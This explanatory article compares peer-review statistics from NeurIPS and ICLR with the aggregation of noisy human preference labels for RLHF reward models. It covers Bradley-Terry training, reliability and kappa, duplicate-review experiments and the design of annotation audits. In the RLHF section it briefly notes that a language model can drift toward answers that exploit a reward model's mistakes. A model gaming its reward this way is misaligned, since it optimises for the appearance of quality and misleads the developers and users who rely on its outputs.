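# What peer review research teaches about aggregating noisy human judgments for reward models

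## What peer reviewers and preference annotators have in common

A reward model is a machine learning model trained on human judgments to score AI outputs. Developers of large language models use the scores to train a model further or to pick the best of several outputs. The judgments come from annotators, who read two or more outputs and record which one they prefer, or rate each output on a scale. Annotators often disagree, so developers have to decide how much of the disagreement is error and what single score an output should get.

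Scientific peer review, like preference annotation, has to combine judgments that disagree. A few experts read and score a paper, and somebody has to turn their differing scores into one decision. Reviewers and annotators are statistically alike because each gives an imperfect measurement of a quality that nobody can observe directly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, describe peer review as "an estimation problem before it is a decision problem", which describes reward modelling equally well.

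### From reviews to a decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the most prominent. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual review procedure. The organisers match each submission to three to five reviewers, using software, the reviewers' bids or both. A reviewer typically takes three to six papers, works alone at first, and doesn't know who the authors are.

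Each reviewer writes a short report and scores the paper. On the NeurIPS (2026) form, reviewers rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They also rate their confidence from 1 ("an educated guess") to 5 (absolute certainty). Each reviewer decides how to combine the four criteria into the overall score.

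The authors then reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and any of them may change a score. An area chair, a more senior researcher who handles perhaps 10 to 20 papers, reads all this and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs check the recommendations, and the program chairs who run the conference make the final decisions.

ICML tells its area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews and not just on aggregate scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes papers that were accepted after area chairs fought for them against the reviewers, and some highly rated papers that were rejected after area chairs found flaws the reviewers had missed. It also reports that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. A reviewer's final score can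 therefore reflect their opinion less accurately than their initial one.

ICLR (2026) had 19,525 valid submissions and collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each. With so few papers per reviewer, two reviewers will rarely have scored several of the same papers, which makes it hard to tell a strict reviewer from one who was assigned weak papers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

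Reward models are part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written answers. Next they collect human comparisons between the model's answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The second stage exists because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

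Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes how developers gather the comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks a preference, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the grades and keep only the winner. The annotators for the best-known models are mostly professionals whom developers hire through data vendors. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Public knowledge of how annotators disagree therefore rests on a handful of datasets that may not resemble those the large laboratories use.

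The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r$ the score that the reward model assigns. The model's assumption is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training on $n$ comparisons means choosing $r$ to minimise

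$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the reward model puts A ahead of B by 1, a label that agrees adds 0.31 to the loss and one that disagrees adds 1.31. Suppose four annotators compare A with B and three prefer A. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals three quarters, at a gap of about 1.1. The gap is the same whether the fourth annotator misread the answers or firmly holds the opposite view. If the pair had only one label, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. In practice, the gap stays limited mostly because the same network has to score all the other answers too.

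This loss depends only on differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. It also has no term for who gave the label, whereas a conference chair at least knows which reviewer gave each score. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating individual raters, starts from this omission, since the usual objective pools all annotators into one likelihood and drops their identities.

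The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Once trained, it can select, by scoring several candidate answers so that the developer keeps the best. Or it can serve as the target of further training, in which the language model $\pi$ is adjusted to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

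The second term penalizes the language model for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### A score model for both

The simplest statistical account of a judge's score has three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

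Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives item $i$, $f_i$ is the item's quality, $b_j$ is the judge's offset (how much higher or lower they generally score than other judges), and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining chance error.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, which they had chaired. On a ten-point scale, the variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for reviewer offsets and 1.27 for the remainder. Differences in how strict reviewers were therefore accounted for under a tenth of the variance, while the remainder was about as large as quality. Cortes and Lawrence call the remainder subjective opinion, but "chance error" would fit equally well, because each reviewer scores a paper only once and the data can't separate a considered view from random variation in that reviewer's scoring.

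Calling $f_i$ "quality" can also mislead, because the model estimates whatever the judges share, right or wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both pick papers by counting references; they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Lambert lists a liking for long answers among the known biases in preference data. If all annotators share it, it becomes part of $f_i$, and adding more annotators won't remove it.

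*PeerReview4All* (2018), a paper on assigning reviewers, rejects the model's assumption that errors are equally large for everyone, because a reviewer will know some areas of a broad conference much better than others. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether $f_i$ always exists, because people asked about values often make up an answer on the spot. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

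Even so, the model connects the two fields. An annotator who compares A with B prefers A when $f_A + b + \varepsilon_A$ exceeds $f_B + b + \varepsilon_B$, so the offset $b$ cancels. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward in place of $f$. Comparison thus removes a bias that conferences need statistical methods to correct. This holds only when one person compares both answers, because pairs built from different people's ratings retain the offsets.

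### Reliability, correlation and kappa

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. For a single raw NeurIPS score it was 1.28 out of 2.79, or 0.46, and removing the offsets raises it to 0.50. Averaging helps more. If $k$ judges make independent errors and their offsets are gone, the reliability of their mean is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)/k},$$

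which comes to 0.75 for three reviewers.

That 0.75 is probably too high. When two NeurIPS committees scored the same 166 papers, their mean scores correlated at only 0.55. The model's 0.50 is for single scores, while each committee averaged at least three, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, though Cortes and Lawrence treat them as a match. The correlation may have fallen short of 0.75 because reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so that some of what the model counts as quality is agreement reached within the committee.

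Reliability also depends on how much the items differ in quality. If the variance in quality is halved and the judges stay the same, the reliability of a single score falls from 0.50 to 0.34. This matters for preference data because developers usually want comparisons between answers from the model they are training, and those answers can be very similar.

The correlation between two judges measures whether they order and space the same items alike. It ignores offsets, so a judge who always scores two points below a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague. Under the additive model, the expected correlation between two judges equals the reliability of a single score with offsets removed.

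Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as accept and reject, and it discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if each judge kept the same overall proportions but chose at random. Suppose two annotators compare 200 pairs of answers, each choosing the left-hand answer half the time, and agree on 150. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50. Now suppose two committees judge 200 papers, each accepts 50, and they too agree on 150. Because both reject most papers, chance alone gives 62.5% agreement, and kappa is only 0.33. Raw agreement is 75% both times.

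For graded scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, in which a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Published values for preference data vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives 0.890 for its own 40,476 comparisons.

Agreement figures are hard to compare because filtering can change them a lot. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), filtering raised kappa for helpfulness ratings from 0.465 to 0.706. The team collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators whom it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. Some of the discarded labels were surely careless, but keeping the three closest of five would raise kappa even if nobody had been careless.

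### Where the comparison holds

| | Conference peer review | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Judges per item | Three to five | Often three to five in public datasets with repeated labels |
| True score | Nobody can observe it | Nobody can observe it, and some annotators may have no settled preference |
| Overlap between judges | Sparse: about four papers per reviewer at ICLR 2026 | Sparse: about 1,000 annotators in *HelpSteer2*, who rarely shared items |
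| Who judges | Researchers in the field | Mostly hired annotators |
| What they record | Absolute scores, with written reasons | Usually a choice between answers |
| What comes out | One decision per paper | A model that scores answers no annotator has seen |
| What happens next | The paper appears, or its authors try elsewhere | Training pushes a language model towards high scores |

Peer reviewers and preference annotators differ less in expertise than they seem to. More than half of the samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* come from subsets annotated by specialists in science, code or languages other than English. Meanwhile, conferences have had to recruit more widely, and the NeurIPS chairs say that less experienced people are more likely to handle a paper as the conference grows.

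The last two rows of the table matter more. A conference needs the right answer for each paper, and three unlucky reviews can get a good one rejected. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons at once, so no particular label has to be right. Independent errors partly cancel across similar items, and they mainly force the developer to buy more data. Errors that annotators share don't cancel, so the reward model learns them as if they were quality, and the language model then trains towards them. If this is right, peer review's methods for correcting individual decisions should matter less for reward models than its methods for finding systematic differences between judges. But this is an inference from how the two procedures work, and the variance figures behind it come from conference reviews, not preference data.

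## How much outcomes change when the judges change

Two committees drawn from the same pool will accept somewhat different papers from the same submissions. The most direct way to measure this arbitrariness is to run the judging twice, which gives two figures that are easy to confuse. The disagreement rate is the share of all papers on which the committees reach different decisions. The flip rate is the share of accepted papers that the other committee would have rejected. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) uses the word "arbitrariness" only for the flip rate. If the disagreement rate is $d$ and each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers, the flip rate is $d/(2a)$, because each committee accepts half of the papers they disagree on. A selective conference can therefore have a low disagreement rate and a high flip rate.

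### The two NeurIPS experiments

At NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, judged twice. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and the area chairs by hand, and both committees put each paper through the full process. The reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, though the area chairs did. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

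| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. This didn't surprise Cortes and Lawrence much, since they had guessed 25% and 20% before seeing the results. The flip rate startled other researchers. The committees made 87 acceptances between them, and the other committee rejected 43 of those papers (49%). Cortes and Lawrence put the uncertainty in that rate at about 13 percentage points either way, because it rests on so few accepted papers.

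Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version as chairs of NeurIPS 2021, when the conference had grown to 9,122 submissions, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They again duplicated a tenth of the papers. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the experiment. Of the duplicated papers, 882 were still under review when authors received their first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of these, or 23.0%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common, so the flip rate was 203 out of 401, or 50.6%. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.

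These numbers need a baseline. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the average rate of 22.7%, the chance of a split on any paper would have been

$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 = 35.1\%.$$

The real committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.34. The 2014 committees did 31% better than chance by the same comparison, so the conference's fivefold growth had no visible effect on how arbitrary its decisions were.

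François suggests a "reject or flip a coin" model of such results. A share $x$ of papers meets basic standards, and every committee rejects the rest. Each committee accepts a paper that meets the standards with probability $y$, so the acceptance rate is $xy$ and the flip rate is $1-y$. François fitted the model to an early flip rate of 60% for 2014, higher than in the published table, and put $x$ at 56%. The 2021 results give $x = 0.46$ and $y = 0.49$. A conference that rejected 54% of its papers and decided each of the others by a fair coin toss would have had about the same flip rate as NeurIPS did that year.

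The fit doesn't show that NeurIPS works this way, because a model with two parameters was bound to match two numbers. A model in which quality varies smoothly and every review contains some error can match them too. The difference matters because adding reviewers would help under the second model but not the first.

The area chairs' accounts suggest that many split papers were close calls. When recommending a decision, chairs could mark it as one that might go the other way. If a split counts as agreement whenever reversing a marked decision would have removed it, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs of split papers the other committee's reviews and got responses on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%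 the chair thought the other committee had been right.

Beygelzimer and colleagues name two problems with their data. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy looked more likely to succeed, and for 50 papers they replied only on the copy with the higher score. This may be why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest, 22.7% against 25.8%. It would also have widened the difference between the two copies, making the committees look less consistent than they were. The effect is probably small, since only two of those 50 papers were accepted. The other problem is that some area chairs changed a decision without updating the mark showing that it could go either way, so the 16.0% figure is approximate.

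### Estimating noise from ordinary reviews

Duplicate review takes a lot of extra work, and the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the whole programme committee's workload. Two studies from 2026 instead use the public scores from ICLR, where each paper already has several reviews. If two reviews of the same paper are hardly more alike than reviews of two different papers, a review must contain little information about the paper.

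*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) analyzes 134,912 reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang models each score as the sum of the paper's hidden quality and an error, rounded to one of the review form's rating levels. Across yearly fits of this model, the share of the variance that comes from the papers ranges from 0.38 to 0.58. A second model predicts the decision from the mean and spread of a paper's scores. Huang then simulates two committees for every paper, drawing separate errors for each around the same hidden quality, and uses the second model to turn each committee's scores into a decision. With the number of reviewers ICLR used each year, the two simulated committees reached different decisions on 20–25% of papers.

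Huang checked the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Its 882 papers included 118 that had been withdrawn, on which the committees could not disagree. Excluding them raises the observed disagreement rate from 23.0% to 26.6%. The model for ICLR 2021 predicts 24.0% for committees of three, which is compatible with the experiment, but 21.9% for committees of four, which is too low. NeurIPS papers that year usually had four reviews, so the method seems to overstate how consistent committees are.

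One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores are final scores, given after reviewers had read each other's opinions, and the model counts any resulting agreement as quality. Another is that the simulated area chairs follow a fixed rule, whereas real ones vary. When Huang let the simulated chairs' decisions vary at random, the prediction for four reviewers rose to 25.7%, close to the real figure.

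The check against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment is also one-sided, because it can rule out that reviewers are much more reliable than Huang estimates, but not that they are much less reliable. Huang reran it with the papers' share of the variance set to 0.2, far below any fitted value, and the prediction still fell within the experiment's margin of error. With the share set to 0.7, the prediction was far off.

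Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, use a similar model on first-round scores, which most reviewers gave before any discussion. They cover the conferences from 2023 to 2027, the last of which had its first reviews in autumn 2026. Quality has a variance of 1 and each review adds an independent error with variance $v$, so two readings of the same paper correlate at

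$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

Their estimate of $v$ rises from 2.73 to 4.21, which means that the correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.19.

From 2023 to 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the correlation between two recorded ratings of a paper fell from 0.24 to 0.19. (Recorded ratings correlate less than the model's underlying readings because of rounding.) The scores suggest that this happened because papers were rated more alike, not because reviewers were careless or overworked. The variance among reviews of one paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell much more, from 0.73 to 0.49. Ratings of 8 ("clear accept") became rarer, and more papers bunched around the acceptance threshold. If the variance between papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the correlation would have risen to 0.26. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the submissions became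 more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high scores.

Huang, by contrast, finds no reliable trend. The papers' share of the variance did not change significantly over the nine years. Simulated disagreement for committees of two rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two thirds of that rise comes from the growing number of authors who withdraw weak papers before a decision. The remaining papers are more closely matched. With withdrawn papers included, the rise is 0.21 points a year and no longer significant.

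The two conclusions are easier to reconcile because the studies use different scores. Arbuzov and colleagues also fitted their model to final scores from 2018 to 2025 and, like Huang, found no trend. They found a decline only in first-round scores, which reviewers give before discussion. Annotators usually label alone, so first-round scores are more comparable to preference data.

Agreement in preference data could decline in the same way if a language model's answers become more alike as it improves. This is an inference from ICLR, but it is a good reason not to take a falling agreement rate as proof that the annotators have got worse.

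### How many judges are enough

The Spearman-Brown formula is the earlier formula for the reliability of an average, written in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between any two of the $k$ judgments:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

$R_k$ is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ judges. At the 2027 figure of 0.19, three reviews give

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.19}{1 + 2 \times 0.19} = 0.41.$$

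Turning the formula round gives the number of judges needed for a chosen reliability:

$$k = \frac{R(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R)}.$$

A reliability of 0.8 would take about 17 reviews per paper.

| Correlation between two judgments | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (ICLR 2027, first round) | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 17 |
| 0.27 (ICLR 2023, first round) | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 11 |
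| 0.50 (NeurIPS 2014, from the score model) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. If each 2014 committee had three reviewers, the correlation of 0.55 between their mean scores implies a correlation of only 0.29 between single reviews. The 2021 committees' final mean scores correlated at 0.586, which Huang calculates would imply 0.26 between single reviews if each committee had four reviewers. Both estimates from the real duplicate experiments are much closer to the ICLR first-round figures than to the score model's 0.50.

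Even when judges err independently, as the formula assumes, each extra judge helps less than the one before. In Huang's simulations, going from two reviewers to four lowers the disagreement rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the work needed for a smaller increase. In their data, ICLR 2027 had 3.09 reviews per paper, down from 3.9 the year before. Going back to 3.9 would take about 33,000 more reviews. At three hours each, they would add about 50 working years to the 188 already spent on the first round.

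The extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% by quality from 58.5% to 60.8% in the simulated conference. That is about 300 more such papers among some 13,000 accepted, or one for roughly every 110 extra reviews. As in the score model, "quality" here means only the part of their judgment that reviewers share.

Arbuzov and colleagues favour dividing the reviewing effort unevenly. In their design, 20 people each rank a short summary of every paper that passes an automated check, and only the highest-ranked papers get three full reviews. In simulation, this finds 76% of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57% when every paper gets three full reviews. It would take about 87 working years for the 2027 submissions. But the simulation assumes that people judge a paper about as well from a summary as from the full text, and they have no measurements to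 support that.

### Agreement in preference data

Preference datasets have no equivalent of the NeurIPS experiments, but they usually report how often individual annotators agree.

In the first large RLHF projects, OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). With chance agreement at 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26.

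Two later datasets can be examined more closely because their makers released the individual labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268. *HelpSteer2* has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and *Diverging Preferences* gives it a kappa of 0.389. That is lower than the values *HelpSteer2*'s makers reported, partly because it includes samples they had dropped for high disagreement and covers preferences, which the researchers derived by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of *HelpSteer2* pairs, annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

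Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so it can go into the Spearman-Brown formula as a rough guide. MultiPref's 0.268 is almost the same as the 0.27 for ICLR in 2023, which suggests that a single preference label is about as noisy as a single peer review. At 0.268, four annotators would have a combined reliability of about 0.59, and reaching 0.8 would take 11. At 0.389, reaching 0.8 would take six or seven. These kappas don't show whether panels of annotators actually gain reliability at the rate the formula predicts.

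Agreement between judges depends heavily on the task. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths, where one path could be demonstrably better. All three agreed on the label for 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.71.

Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted, and they mean little without that rule. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they avoided opposite verdicts 90.0% of the time, because most disagreements were between a tie and a preference. The labels could look nearly worthless or excellent, depending on which of the two numbers a reader saw.

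### Whether annotators repeat their own choices

Two annotators can disagree because their views differ or because each is inconsistent. Separating these causes requires asking the same person the same question again. This is easy to do with preference labels, but surprisingly few studies have done it.

The most direct test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 73.9% of the 46 choices where they had first called one answer "much" better, and 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better. That difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small enough that it could easily be luck.

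Taken at face value, 68% is low enough that inconsistency alone could in principle produce as much disagreement as there was in the early Anthropic and OpenAI projects. Suppose everyone has a steady preference and each choice matches it with the same probability. That probability would have to be 80% for people to repeat themselves 68% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would then also agree only 68% of the time, which lies between the Anthropic and OpenAI figures. Ten people and 75 comparisons are too few to establish that inconsistency did cause the disagreement. The 68% may also slightly understate consistency, because people could answer "about the same" the second time, which doesn't count as a repeat.

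In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the answers in the opposite order. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same rating for overall similarity 16 times, for form 18 times and for meaning 19 times, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. This is indirect evidence about preference judgments, because the annotators rated similarity, which may be easier to judge consistently.

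Ghafouri and colleagues studied repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. One annotator rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers chose inconsistent cases to study their causes, so the examples show that large reversals happen but not how often.

### Auditing a preference dataset

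Agreement between individual annotators doesn't determine how arbitrary a dataset is, because developers often combine several labels. Suppose two annotators agree 72.6% of the time, the early OpenAI figure, and a majority of three decides each pair. If all pairs are equally hard, each annotator picks the better answer about 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time, and two separate panels agree on 87% of pairs. But if everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, as in François's coin-flipping conference, individuals still agree 72.6% of the time, and so do panels of any size. Developers can tell the two cases apart by having a second panel label the same pairs and measuring how often the panels agree.

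In an audit modelled on NeurIPS, the developer draws a random sample of pairs before labelling starts. Each pair goes to two panels with no members in common, drawn at random from the usual pool. The panels have the usual size and instructions, and nobody on them knows which pairs are duplicates. The developer combines each panel's labels by the usual rule and reports how often the two results differ, next to the rate expected by chance. Some annotators also see a few of their earlier pairs again several days later, with the answers in the opposite order.

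With 2,000 pairs, a disagreement rate of around 30% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A second panel of three would add 6,000 labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that its annotated pairs cost 10 to 70 US cents each. If each label cost that much, the second panel would cost $600 to $4,200, though specialists would charge far more.

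A conference can stop there, but a reward model's labels are only its training data. A fuller audit would have two panels label the same larger set, train one reward model on each panel's labels, and check how often the two models choose different answers from the same candidates. Because training is also somewhat random, two models trained on identical labels with different random seeds would serve as a control.

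Developers who already have several labels per response pair can try a cheaper version of the audit. For example, they can split MultiPref's four annotators into two groups of two, much as Huang split ICLR's reviewers, and measure how often the groups disagree. None of the preference studies described above ran the full audit, so its value for reward models is inferred from peer review.

### More labels per pair or more pairs

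A developer who can afford 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. A conference hardly faces this choice, since it has to decide on every paper. There is a simple argument for labeling more pairs when training a reward model.

Suppose the developer wants to learn how strongly people favour answers with some feature, such as a worked example. The preference varies from pair to pair with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and labels of the same pair vary with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With $n$ pairs and $k$ labels on each, the total is $B = nk$ labels and the variance of the estimated average is

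$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nk} = \frac{k\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}{B}.$$

For a fixed $B$, this is smallest when $k = 1$, because labeling a new pair averages out both kinds of variation, while adding a second label to an already labeled pair averages out only one of them.

The answer changes if new pairs are expensive. If each pair costs $c_p$ to prepare and each label costs $c_l$, the best number of labels per pair is

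$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_p^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_l}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives less. When a language model generates the answers to existing prompts for almost nothing, one label is enough. If an expert has to write each prompt at four times the cost of a label, and labels vary four times as much as pairs do, the formula gives four. A reward model learns a great many tendencies at once and not a single average, so this is only a guide.

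Experiments provide some evidence on this question but don't settle it. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found that, for the same total number of labels, a search system trained with one relevant passage marked for each of many queries did better than one trained with up to four marked for each of fewer queries. But the extra labels for each query went to different passages, so they weren't repeat judgments of the same item.

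*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) trained reward models on simulated labels. It varied the accuracy of 40,000 labels and, separately, varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed accuracy. Bradley-Terry models beat ordinary classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers improved more steadily as labels were added. The best tradeoff between the accuracy and number of labels may therefore depend on the training method.

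*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used a fixed budget for test data. Comparing more answers per prompt improved predictions of how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers, but the benefit soon shrank.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the clearest warning against simply adding more pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement. When the pairs were curated using human labels and AI checks, performance rose steadily, and a model trained on just 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was far larger. This wasn't a test of repeated labels either, but it shows that the argument for more pairs depends on errors canceling out, and many may not in a large uncurated collection.

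Single labels also conceal disagreement. A developer with one label per pair can't tell whether everyone would agree on a pair or split evenly. The most sensible compromise is probably to label most training pairs once and collect repeat labels for a random audit subset and for the pairs that will later test the reward model. The right size for the subset depends on why annotators disagree, because more labels can average out careless errors but can't resolve differences in preference.

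## Error, ambiguity and real differences of preference

Two annotators may choose different answers because one of them made a mistake, because the answers are almost equally good, because the instructions are vague enough to allow either choice, or because the two people want different things. A developer would like to correct mistakes, treat near ties as ties, rewrite vague instructions and keep both sides where preferences really differ, but the labels alone often don't show which case applies.

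### One set of labels, three explanations

Suppose annotators compare a long answer with a short one for many similar prompts, and 70% of the labels favour the long answer. Three different groups could produce that figure. Perhaps everybody prefers long answers and 30% of the labels are mistakes. Perhaps nobody cares much, and each person picks the long answer 70% of the time. Or perhaps 70% of people always want the long answer and 30% always want the short one.

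| | Mistakes | Near ties | Different tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the long answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two people agree on a pair | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| One person repeats their own choice | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| Long answers one person picks in ten pairs | About 7 | About 7 | 10 or 0 |
| Strength of preference | Often strong | Slight | Often strong |
| On rereading the pair | Corrects the slip | Has no firm view | Stands by the choice |

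One label per pair gives only the first row. A second annotator adds the second row, but this doesn't distinguish the columns, because the chance of agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% in all of them. Repeated labels are more useful when pairs differ from each other. If the disagreement is concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

A developer who has annotator identifiers can recognize the case in the fourth row even when every pair has a single label, because the same people keep choosing short answers. The identifiers aren't enough to distinguish mistakes from near ties. The developer also needs to know how strongly annotators preferred the answer they chose, or to ask them to judge the pair again.

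Even these checks can fail when the instructions are vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Someone who sticks to one reading will make the same choices each time, so the effect of a badly worded task can look just like a difference in taste. To distinguish the two, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the question, or test whether groups of annotators respond differently to particular items.

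### What split committees disagree about

Cortes and Lawrence suggest that the "subjective" half of the variance in NeurIPS scores (1.27) comes from differences in expertise or perspective. Separating such lasting views from slips would take a second score from the same reviewer for the same paper some time later. The score model would then be

$$y_{ijt} = f_i + b_j + g_{ij} + e_{ijt},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s lasting personal view of paper $i$ and $e_{ijt}$ is the error on occasion $t$. With offsets removed, a reviewer's two scores would correlate at

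$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If that correlation were 0.8, lasting views would account for 0.76 of the 1.27 and error for 0.51. If it were 0.5, the "subjective" half would be all error.

The 2021 survey of chairs whose committees had disagreed about a paper gives better evidence of the causes, since the chairs could read both sets of reviews. They could answer that the paper was borderline, that their own committee was right or that the other committee was right. These answers don't reliably separate near ties, real differences of preference and mistakes, because a chair can stand by a mistaken decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions are hard to change once people have formed them. They also describe cases in which one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the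 other had missed. The share of mistakes is therefore probably higher than the 7% of responses that sided with the other committee. Both committees gave feedback on only 18 papers, too few to check one chair's account against the other's.

Reviewers rarely found a mistake serious enough to decide a paper's outcome. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Only four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for this reason, about 2% of the split papers. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

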